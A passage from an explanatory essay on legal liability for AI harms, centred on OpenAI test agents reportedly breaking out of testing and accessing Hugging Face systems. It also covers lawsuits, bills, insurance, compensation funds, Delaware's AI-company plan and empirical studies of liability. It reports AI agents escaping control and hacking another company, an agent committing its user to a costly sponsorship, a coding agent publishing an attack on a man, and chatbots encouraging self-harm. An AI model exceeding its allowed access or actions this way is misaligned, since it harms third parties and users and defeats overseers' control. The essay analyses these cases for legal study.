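| A shopper sends an agent to her own account on a site that bans agents | The shopper | Disputed, because the account is hers |
| A user asks an agent for information, and it hacks a website to get it | The user | No |
| A developer tests an agent, and it hacks another company | The developer | Only if its staff knew |

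In the third case, there may be no hacking offence. The user accessed the system without meaning to, and the developer, on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, may not have accessed it. In a comment below McCarthy's article, Goldman writes that courts will now closely examine what the provider does to help its users, and that at some "currently invisible line" the provider will become the one who acts. A provider that wants to avoid crossing that line has a reason to route its agents through customers' computers, though this would not make the agents less likely to hack.

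### What Hugging Face could claim

In civil law, the break-in looks most like negligence. OpenAI was running agents it knew might be able to hack, and Hugging Face could name precautions that might have stopped them. OpenAI has since adopted several. It is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face could normally use these changes in court only if OpenAI denied that they were feasible.

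A negligence claim would be weakest on the kind of loss. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing services were unaffected. Its own costs are therefore probably staff time spent on investigation and repairs, and OpenAI could argue that these are purely financial losses, which negligence law doesn't normally cover. The CFAA lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year, but they must prove intentional access, just as a prosecutor must. Product liability fits poorly because OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not sold them to anyone.

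Jack Nelson, a lawyer and head of security at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to someone who keeps a tiger and doesn't lock the cage. Blaming the keeper for the unlocked cage is a negligence claim, but a tiger's keeper has to pay for the harm it does even if he locked the cage.

Hugging Face has not sued. Tyler Whitmer, who founded a legal nonprofit that has, calls Hugging Face the obvious claimant and says there are "structural reasons" for its inaction. He did not explain them, but companies that depend on one another often avoid suing each other. A liability rule deters nobody if the victims would rather preserve those relationships than sue.

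### *LASST v. OpenAI*

Whitmer's organisation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. The claim, described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant treat a breach of almost any other law as an unfair business practice. The law OpenAI allegedly breached is California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes access to it.

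That wording helps LASST's case more than the federal statute does, because a company that launches agents can cause access to a system without accessing it itself. The Ninth Circuit thought Amazon's claim under the same California law would probably fail too. But Perplexity was following a shopper's instructions, and a federal court's reading of state law does not bind California courts.

LASST still has to prove knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also argues that OpenAI's conduct was unfair in itself, because the company left others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

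LASST was not hacked, so it must show a loss of its own. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the break-in instead of doing other work. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, but only for work that was part of the organisation's existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably argue that LASST's briefings were preparation, because it sued within weeks of holding them.

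LASST cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. The section, added by AB 316, took effect in January 2026 and bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, and OpenAI did all three.

The section leaves most other defences in place:

- The AI did not cause the harm.
- The defendant could not have foreseen the harm.
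- Somebody else was partly to blame.
- The claimant has not proved every element of the claim, such as carelessness or knowledge.

The last of these matters most here. OpenAI cannot argue that the agents acted alone, but it can argue that none of its staff knew what the agents were doing. A judge will have to separate these similar arguments. If OpenAI could not mention the agents' independence at all, it could not explain why its staff were unaware of the break-in, and the section would turn a law about knowing access into strict liability. The legislature does not seem to have gone that far, since it kept foreseeability as a defence. The section would not help a prosecutor, because it concerns harm to a plaintiff and a criminal case has no plaintiff.

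OpenAI accepts that the break-in was a serious incident, but its spokesman Drew Pusateri called the lawsuit "completely without merit". No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

Even a win for LASST might change less than it hopes. LASST is asking only for court orders, not damages. One order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. If agents broke out again and no employee knew, OpenAI could say that it had obeyed the order.

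### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a stronger case on 16 November 2026. He is suing under the same Unfair Competition Law, but a state does not have to show that it lost anything. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. He also alleges that it admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

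The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. If a court counted every loss of control as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Counting each of the roughly 700 agents involved at Hugging Face as a violation would bring the penalty to $3.5m. Courts have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a violation, and misleading statements to the public could add many more. But penalties on this scale would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for orders to stop them.

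Bonta's second claim is public nuisance, meaning interference with a right that a whole community shares. California cities and counties used it to make paint companies help pay for dealing with lead paint in old homes, and the case settled for $305m in 2019. They had to show that the companies knew the paint was dangerous when they promoted it. A similar test would suit Bonta, because he could more easily prove that OpenAI knew its agents were dangerous than that it knew they were inside Hugging Face. His difficulty will be showing that a general danger to computer networks is a nuisance when the known victims are particular organisations.

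OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It also pointed out that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. The first argument may hurt OpenAI's case, because a problem that every laboratory knows about is foreseeable. The second deserves more sympathy, because fewer companies will publish their failures if those that do are sued while others stay quiet. Bonta responds that OpenAI did not publish most of its failures.

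### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, suggests that Congress may have to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists as S. 5051, is a different bill.

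The Hawley–Murphy bill, as summarised by 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets different standards for operators and developers. An operator is liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer is liable if it did not put reasonable safeguards in place against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of it. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

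The standard for operators is awkward because an agent has no state of mind and so cannot be reckless in the legal sense. The standard probably means that the operator knew of the danger and went ahead. On that reading, a small business that gives an agent a routine task would not be liable, and neither would most users who don't know what their agents can do.

The standard for developers is far easier for prosecutors to meet. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a developer could be guilty without actual knowledge. For the most capable models, what the developer knew or should have known would hardly be in dispute. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so it could not deny knowing that they might have some. The main question at trial would be whether its safeguards were reasonable, which means applying the Hand formula in a criminal court, with proof beyond reasonable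 doubt.

When Hawley announced his plans in late September, he described a test that would be harder for prosecutors to meet, with AI firms liable for "reckless design" and users for reckless deployment, Roll Call reported. The looser "should have known" standard is normal for a civil claim, because victims of careless companies can usually sue. Recklessness is the better standard for a crime that can lead to prison. It would cover a manager who read a warning and ignored it, but not an engineer who simply misjudged how well a test environment would hold. One advantage of the looser standard is that a company could not protect itself by failing to investigate what its agents could do.

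OpenAI was both the developer and the operator in July, so either standard could have applied to it. But the US Constitution forbids retrospective criminal laws, so Congress cannot now make the Hugging Face break-in a crime. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it before then.

Ohm also wants Congress to make AI companies strictly liable when their agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Victims of the worst attacks would then not have to prove what anybody knew. The rule wouldn't help Hugging Face, which suffered none of those harms. For ordinary hacking, he proposes letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

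### The dispute over an exemption

Some senators want to extend liability, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the AI laboratories were asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposed. ABC News compared the possible fight to the long argument over internet companies' protection under Section 230.

People often confuse requests for an exemption from antitrust law, the rules against rivals colluding, with requests for an exemption from liability. Hawley has attacked the companies for seeking an antitrust exemption, which might let laboratories agree on safety precautions, or on slowing down, without facing a competition case. It would not affect Hugging Face's right to sue. An exemption from liability would leave the companies free to compete and victims without a claim.

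The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would create a narrow liability exemption. It would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI systems with clients. Developers would have to publish information about how the system works and its limits, and would lose the protection if they were reckless. The exemption would not have covered the break-ins, because no professional was using the agents.

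The strongest argument for a broader exemption is that OpenAI was running a safety test. Companies need to test whether their models can hack before releasing them, and the threat of a lawsuit over every failed test might lead them to test less. But a chemical company that tests explosives is also doing something useful, and it is still liable if an explosion destroys a neighbor's house. The threat of lawsuits would discourage testing only if companies could release untested models without being liable for the harm those models cause, and an exemption would make that more likely.

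Negligence law already protects a company that ran its test carefully, so an exemption would matter most to companies that did not. It would also take away the claim that best fits what happened at Hugging Face. Hawley proposed an alternative at the hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it". That goes further than his own bill, under which a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing even if its agents had broken in.

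## What could be used instead of accident law and criminal law?

Hawley's "if you break it, you pay for it" works only if the victim can identify the responsible company and that company has the money. A lawsuit starts after the damage, which is too late if the damage is catastrophic. Some alternatives set money aside beforehand. Others change whom a victim can sue, or let the state act before anyone gets hurt.

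### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance leaves the liability rules unchanged but ensures there is money to pay claims. A company would have to buy cover before deploying an AI system, as drivers do before taking a car on the road. The insurer pays the victim and recovers the cost through premiums, so AI companies and their customers ultimately pay. The scheme rewards care if careful companies pay lower premiums. Yao suggests that insurers could charge less for AI agents that ask permission before risky actions and keep reliable logs, since an insurer can check for those features.

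Compulsory insurance works only if insurers sell the cover, and some American insurers have been pulling back. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, issued optional clauses that took effect in January 2026 and let insurers exclude harm arising from generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an exclusion for directors' and professionals' policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Verisk's clauses would probably not apply to a delivery robot's driving software, because it does not generate text or pictures, but they would apply to a shop's chatbot.

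Insurers worry less about the size of any one claim than about thousands of claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1m claim. If the claims are independent, it pays about $100m a year and almost never more than $130m. If every business uses the same model, and there is a 1% chance a year that a fault in it harms all their customers, the average cost is still $100m. But it arrives as a single bill:

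10,000 × $1m = $10bn

Specialist insurers have filled part of the gap. Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI performs much worse than expected. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched policies for AI agents, which must first pass an audit against the company's own safety standard. HSB, part of Munich Re, introduced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026.

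These policies suit a business whose chatbot misquotes a price, but they are far too small for a frontier developer. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for AI risks, and that it and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Compulsory insurance could therefore work soon for robots and customer-service agents, where losses are modest and separate. For catastrophes, someone other than a single insurer has to guarantee payment.

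### Funds that pay without proof of fault

Three existing schemes compensate people without asking whether anyone was careless.

| Scheme | Where the money comes from | What the victim must show | Can the victim still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (US nuclear power, 1957) | Operators' insurance, then payments from every operator | In the worst accidents, only that the accident caused the harm | Yes, but a cap limits the total |
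| Vaccine injury programme (US, 1986) | A tax on each dose | A listed injury within a set time, or proof that the vaccine caused it | Only after claiming from the fund, and not over the vaccine's design |
| New Zealand's accident scheme (1974) | Levies on employers, earners and motorists, and general taxes | An injury caused by an accident | Only for punitive damages |

Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large nuclear plant must carry $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $166m for each reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the money available is

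$0.5bn + (95 × $0.166bn) ≈ $16bn

The US cap on liability for nuclear accidents protects everyone involved, including the companies that designed the reactor. Congress has promised to consider what to do about losses above the cap, but victims are not guaranteed more compensation. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20tn, well over $100bn. The cap is a subsidy because operators would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents.

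Sharing the payments would weaken each developer's incentive to prevent disasters, but it would give the other developers a reason to make it take precautions. Suppose ten AI developers agreed to split the cost of any $50bn disaster equally, and one of them could spend $100m to cut its chance of causing one by a percentage point. That would save $500m of expected harm, but only $50m of it would be the developer's own money, so it would not spend the $100m. The other nine would save $450m between them, so they would have a strong reason to make it spend the money. American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. AI developers that tried the same might need the antitrust exemption that some of them want, because they would be telling competitors how to run their businesses.

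The vaccine programme goes further in protecting manufacturers. Congress created it after lawsuits had driven several of them out of the market. Its compensation fund comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against. If a child suffers a listed injury within the listed period, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The programme caps awards for pain and suffering at $250,000. The fund has paid out more than $5bn since 1988.

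Careful and careless manufacturers pay the same tax, so the fund itself gives them no reason to make safer vaccines. That incentive comes from the regulator that tests vaccines before approving them, and the United States has no equivalent for frontier AI. The list of injuries would also be hard to adapt to AI. Doctors can say which reactions follow a vaccine and how soon, but chatbots contribute to psychosis, fraud and suicide through conversations that differ for every user.

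New Zealand's scheme covers nearly every accidental injury, whatever caused it. A cyclist hit by a delivery robot there would get treatment and 80% of her lost wages after the first week, without anyone having to establish why the robot swerved. In return, she could not sue for compensation for the injury. The scheme would not replace her bicycle. It would also leave out most people harmed by chatbots, because it generally covers mental injury only when it follows a physical injury, a sexual crime or a traumatic event at work. An American developer pays no levy to New Zealand, however many people its robots injure there.

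A fund for AI could avoid the flat charge by making developers with worse accident records pay more, as workers' compensation schemes do with employers. That works for frequent small accidents but does little for rare disasters, because developers have no record of disasters until one happens.

### Making the AI a legal person

If nobody human is at fault, the law could make the AI system itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems should have no legal personality. Courts and legislatures still treat AI as an object wherever they have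 ruled on the matter, according to Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are registered, now has a more practical plan. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes an AI agent called Luna that already sets prices, orders stock and hires staff at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. If Luna underpays a worker, that worker can sue the human-run company behind the shop. Delaware would let an agent like Luna legally manage a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

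In July 2026, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, whose firm Norm Ai leads the project's private side, set out a plan for a new legal entity called an AIC. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says an AIC could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. It would have a single owner, called its member, who must keep it adequately funded. The member would not have to pay the AIC's debts unless the member failed to fund it, used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law, or knew, or should have known, that it was acting outside its stated purpose.

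The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would set up a closely supervised 30-month trial. A company applying to join would have to report harmful incidents, be able to shut the agent down, and prove that it and its AIC have enough capital. The company could ask for exemptions from state regulations but not from criminal or consumer-protection law. The AIC would also have to warn its customers and suppliers that they are taking part in an experiment.

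The main objection is the judgment-proof problem again, since an AI with few assets would shield the people who profit from it. If the robot firm moved its robots into an AIC with only $1m, the AIC would skip the tests, because under strict liability they would be worth paying for only if it had more than $5m. It would face the whole cost of a $10m accident only if it had $10m or insurance for that amount. Whether this works therefore depends mostly on how much capital Delaware requires. A fixed minimum might be enough for a shop but far too low for an agent that manages thousands of customers' savings.

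Supporters reply that ordinary companies already protect their owners. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, compares the AIC to any limited liability company and says the shield is the reason a business would join the trial (Spotlight Delaware (2026)). Under the draft, applicants are not immune from civil damages for their own acts or omissions, so an injured person might still sue a careless member directly. The shield is most useful to a member whose carelessness nobody can prove, a situation that AI makes common.

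An ordinary company also has human managers. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, in a 2026 paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that legal persons have always acted through people whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. This was true of Roman associations and is true today of Hindu idols and rivers with legal rights. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that enforcement matters more. Her point applies only partly to an AIC, because its member is a person or company that a court can find. But the member need not know what the agent has decided, and a court cannot imprison the agent.

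The plan has other critics. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that one of the plan's two authors would help run the trial and the other founded the firm that is building it. Delaware would also collect fees from each new AIC, and the draft would exempt many of the records participants submit from the state's freedom of information law. In October 2026 James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan and warned of federal legislation, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). As of 19 November the bill was still a draft, and its backers expect to introduce it in 2027.

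Scholars disagree about whether personhood is worth granting. Brensing (2026) favours a limited version, through a two-tier company structure that he is preparing to test with companies in the European Union. Herbosch thinks existing law could handle today's AI agents much like ordinary products, if courts treated bad training data as a manufacturing defect, for which developers are strictly liable. Nay is closer to Herbosch than the Delaware plan suggests. In *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), he and the law professor Daniel Gervais argue that the law can get the practical benefits of personhood without granting it, by attributing an AI system's conduct to people and firms.

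Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of personhood that the debate often confuses. The law creates companies as persons for convenience and can abolish them, whereas it merely recognises human beings as persons, with rights that no legislature invented. Delaware is offering the first kind. Whether some future AI might deserve the second depends on the AI's own nature, and the answer would not determine who should pay an injured cyclist.

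### Judging AI by what a reasonable person would do

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin also want to attribute AI conduct to people, but they would change the mental element instead of the company. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) starts from the problem that many legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer intended. If an AI system intends nothing, a company might escape liability by using the system in place of an employee.

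Ayres and Balkin borrow two techniques from existing law. The first is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, much as courts already treat someone who knows that his act is almost certain to injure another person as having meant to do it. The second is to ignore intentions and ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program behaved reasonably. Where the law requires more than reasonable care from a human, as it does from a trustee looking after someone's money, it would require the same of a company that gives the job to an AI.

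Ayres and Balkin would make designers and users pay, under a rule that rewards sensible precautions. Starbuck currently has to show that people at Google knew its chatbot's statements about him were false or recklessly ignored the risk. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist, so he would have to show only that Google failed to take reasonable steps, such as choosing training material carefully, filtering out harmful statements and testing. A warning label would not excuse a careless design. Walters would still have had a problem, because he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done.

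Ayres and Balkin's justification is that the actual malice rule protects human freedom. People who fear being sued over honest mistakes may stay silent about politicians, but a program has no such fear. This argument is weak because the program's developer does fear lawsuits. OpenAI has already stopped ChatGPT from discussing certain people, and a developer liable for every careless error about a public figure might block answers about most public figures. Ayres and Balkin reply that readers' interest in receiving speech has never given it more legal protection than the speaker's interest does. That is true of the legal standard, but the standard is easy for speakers to meet partly because readers lose out when speakers are cautious.

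The proposal is also easier to accept in claims for damages than in criminal cases. If a court presumed that OpenAI's agents meant to enter Hugging Face's systems, and then attributed that intention to OpenAI's staff, an engineer could go to prison for a mistake. The court could avoid this by asking only whether the company took reasonable care, but the offence would then be one of negligence.

### Who planned the harmful step?

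Ayres and Balkin say little about how to divide the blame when a user gives the instruction and the agent chooses the method. Yao's framework focuses on this problem. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained shared action through plans that fit together, and asks who planned the step that caused the harm.

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to buy a sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Heyneman had planned to go to Davos but not to spend that money. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor, sets the goal and leaves the methods to the contractor. Such a client is not normally liable for how the contractor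 does the work.

| What happened | Who planned the harmful step | Who would usually answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits its user to a sponsorship | The agent, in pursuit of the user's goal | Developer or deployer, unless the user gave it free rein to spend |
| Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | ChatGPT suggested the cases and the lawyers used them | The lawyers, if the system warned them to check; otherwise the developer may share the blame |
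| Companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm | The chatbot, against anything the user wanted | Developer, under strict product liability |
| Coding agent publishes an attack on a man who rejected its work | The agent, after its operator let it blog unsupervised | Operator and developer, depending on the permissions and safeguards |

A court would examine the agent's log and ask whether the user had set a goal, whether the agent's steps connected that goal to the harm, whether the agent had permission for the harmful step, and whether it should have asked for confirmation first. Developers would have to make agents ask for confirmation before spending large sums, publishing accusations or doing anything irreversible. They would also have to show how certain an answer is, check at intervals that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter.

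The defendant usually controls the logs, so Yao would count missing or selective records against whoever was supposed to keep them. Users may also learn to click "yes" without reading, which Yao accepts would weaken the confirmation rule. Under the contractor comparison, a user who directs each step is more likely to be liable than one who types a single vague instruction, so the framework may reward people for supervising less. Yao partly addresses this by accepting that a user who knowingly hands over wide authority can bear some of the blame. The framework only decides who is responsible, so it does not help a victim whose defendant has no money.

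### Consumer-protection suits

All of these schemes depend on a victim making a claim. State attorneys general don't need a victim's claim to sue companies that treat consumers deceptively or unfairly. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to confide in it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI says that ChatGPT has safeguards for teenagers and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average.

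The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. A state suing over deception has to show that the company misled people, which avoids the argument over whether a different design would have saved a particular teenager. The money the company pays goes mostly to the state, not to the families. The weakness of the rule is that it rewards accurate marketing, so a company can comply by promising less without making the product safer.

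Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Many states use a similar test. This comparison of harm and benefit resembles the Hand formula, but a public official brings the case instead of a victim. The penalties can be much larger than any one family's damages. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18bn settlement of nearly every state's claims over children's safety on its platforms.

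Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman, filed in June, seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At that maximum, a thousand violations would cost $10m and a million would cost $10bn, so the total would depend mainly on how a court counts violations. Other states are investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The Alabama Attorney General's Office is examining whether OpenAI's failure to control its agents broke the state's consumer-protection law, although the victim was another AI company, not a consumer.

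The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection nationally, began its own inquiry in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency confirmed it had demanded documents from both companies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Its power to demand documents may be more useful than its fines, since a victim who sued would wait years to see the same evidence. But an agency can lose interest when its leadership changes, and attorneys general are usually elected, so they may not pursue the companies that do the most harm.

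### Asking a court to stop development

On 28 September 2026, Florida asked a judge for a temporary order against OpenAI, a more drastic remedy than a fine. The order would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The halt would last until OpenAI had added more safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

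On 12 November Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Private groups, including LASST, which sued OpenAI under one of the same laws, have to show that they lost money or property.

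An injunction, a court order that can forbid a company from taking a risk, deals with the judgment-proof problem. Damages let a company take the risk and pay later, if it can, whereas an injunction prevents the risk, so it does not matter that no company could pay for a catastrophe. The company bears the cost of the delay, so it has a strong reason to satisfy whoever decides when work can resume.

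Courts are poorly equipped to issue one. Federal judges require a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction to show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible, and state courts apply similar tests. Suppose a new model carries a 1% chance of a $1tn disaster. The expected harm is

1% × $1tn = $10bn

which would justify a great deal of caution, but a 1% risk is not "likely" in the usual sense. The company leaders' warnings help to show that the danger is foreseeable, and they do not make it probable. A judge would also have to say what counts as safe enough, a question on which the experts disagree. Public Citizen's suit covers five developers, while Florida's would hold back one company as its rivals carried on. In either case the order would not bind a laboratory abroad. An injunction is easier to defend when it requires something specific, such as verifying users' ages or an outside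 test before release.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a set safety standard, so developers know in advance what they have to do. The protection can be complete immunity, a defence the company has to prove, or a presumption of reasonable care that a victim can try to rebut. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow recognised cybersecurity standards a defence against data-breach claims. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but only against enforcement by the state's attorney general. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not become law, would have gone further by letting approved private bodies certify AI developers, who could then have used the certificate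 as a defence in injury cases.

The case for a safe harbour is strongest for companies that are neither rich nor penniless. The robot firm worth $4m tested its robots when testing freed it from liability, but not when it had to pay for every accident. Negligence law is also meant to free careful companies from liability, but a company cannot be sure beforehand what a jury will consider reasonable. Certainty also helps small developers, who cannot afford to go to court to find out whether they were careful enough. Herbosch also wants society to bear part of the risk, so that liability does not delay technology whose benefits developers cannot charge for.

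A safe harbour leaves victims to bear the losses that the company no longer does. It also leads companies to do only what the standard lists. If the standard covered only the documented test drives, the robot firm would skip its search for rare failures, as it did when a court could check only its reports. The cost to society would again rise from $0.7m to $0.9m a year. The harm grows as the technology changes, because a standard written for one generation of models will miss the dangers of the next. The companies that know most about those dangers would also have the most influence over the standard's wording.

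The legal protection a company gets for meeting a standard should depend on how good the standard is. American medical device makers get broad protection from state lawsuits when the Food and Drug Administration has approved a device after its most demanding review, which examines that device in detail. No comparable test exists for a frontier model. A certificate that a developer has written and followed a safety policy is much weaker evidence of safety, so it should bring less protection. Compliance could protect a company from punitive damages, or create a presumption of care that a victim could rebut by showing that the company knew of a danger the standard had missed. If courts also counted a failure to look for such dangers against the company, it would still have a reason to look for them.

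## Has liability made products safer in practice?

The arguments for strict liability, compulsory insurance and safe harbours rest on predictions about how people react when they may have to pay for accidents. Economists have tested some of these predictions on cars, small aircraft and medical implants. Accidents also depend on technology, traffic and much else, so economists look for changes in the law that affected some people or products and not others. For AI there is little evidence beyond a few companies' behaviour after lawsuits, some experiments and several mathematical models.

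### Drivers and pilots

By 1975, 16 American states had adopted no-fault car insurance. Drivers there claim for their injuries from their own insurer, and in most of these states they can sue the other driver only in serious cases. If liability makes drivers more careful, limiting it should have raised traffic deaths. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied every state from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that limiting lawsuits raised deaths by about 6%.

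Earlier studies disagreed on whether no-fault laws increased deaths. One found in 1982 that they did, a second team reran that analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and two others found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia argue that these studies mixed up two changes, because states that limited lawsuits also made insurance compulsory. They separated the two by looking at states that had only compulsory insurance. The size of the effect is still uncertain. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulated the paper, put it at 10% in a plain-language summary.

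Compulsory insurance also raised deaths, presumably because newly insured drivers had less to lose. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, likewise found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum cover. With pollution, by contrast, compulsory insurance can improve matters, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reports strong evidence that firms too poor to pay for environmental damage take less care. Insurers can inspect a firm's storage tanks, but in the years of the driving studies they had little ability to monitor how their customers drove.

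Small aircraft are the best-known case in which less liability went with fewer accidents. In 1994 Congress barred most product liability claims against the makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used records from 1982 to 2003 for a sample of 20,000 aircraft, half of which had had an accident, and weighted the results to match the whole fleet. A plane's design doesn't change when it turns 18, but its owner can no longer bring most liability claims against the maker, so any sudden change in accidents at that age should come from the people who own and fly it.

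Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) reports the published finding that ending aircraft makers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. Owners retired old planes, and pilots flew less at night, wore seat belts more and filed more flight plans. Tabarrok thinks modest cuts in flying and shifts in when people flew explain most of the improvement, which fits Shavell's point that victims also choose how much of a risky activity to do.

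The study cannot show whether the threat of lawsuits made manufacturers design safer planes in the first place, because every plane that liability stopped covering was already 18 years old. Its lesson for AI also depends on how much control the victim has. A driver using Autopilot has some of a pilot's control, but a cyclist hit by a delivery robot has very little. A company that hosts a chatbot can also change it every week, whereas Cessna could not redesign a plane it had sold in 1970.

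### Research, patents and new products

It is harder to see whether liability improves design, so economists have mostly counted research spending, patents and new products. In 1993 W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared the research spending of large American manufacturers in the 1980s with what each paid for liability insurance. Firms with higher liability costs generally did more research. They estimated that average liability costs raised research spending relative to firm size by 15%, but that very high costs reduced it. They could not fully rule out that inventive firms sell riskier products and so pay more for insurance.

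Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, examined a case where liability reduced innovation. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants caused widespread problems. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Implants were a tiny market for such suppliers, and many stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants.

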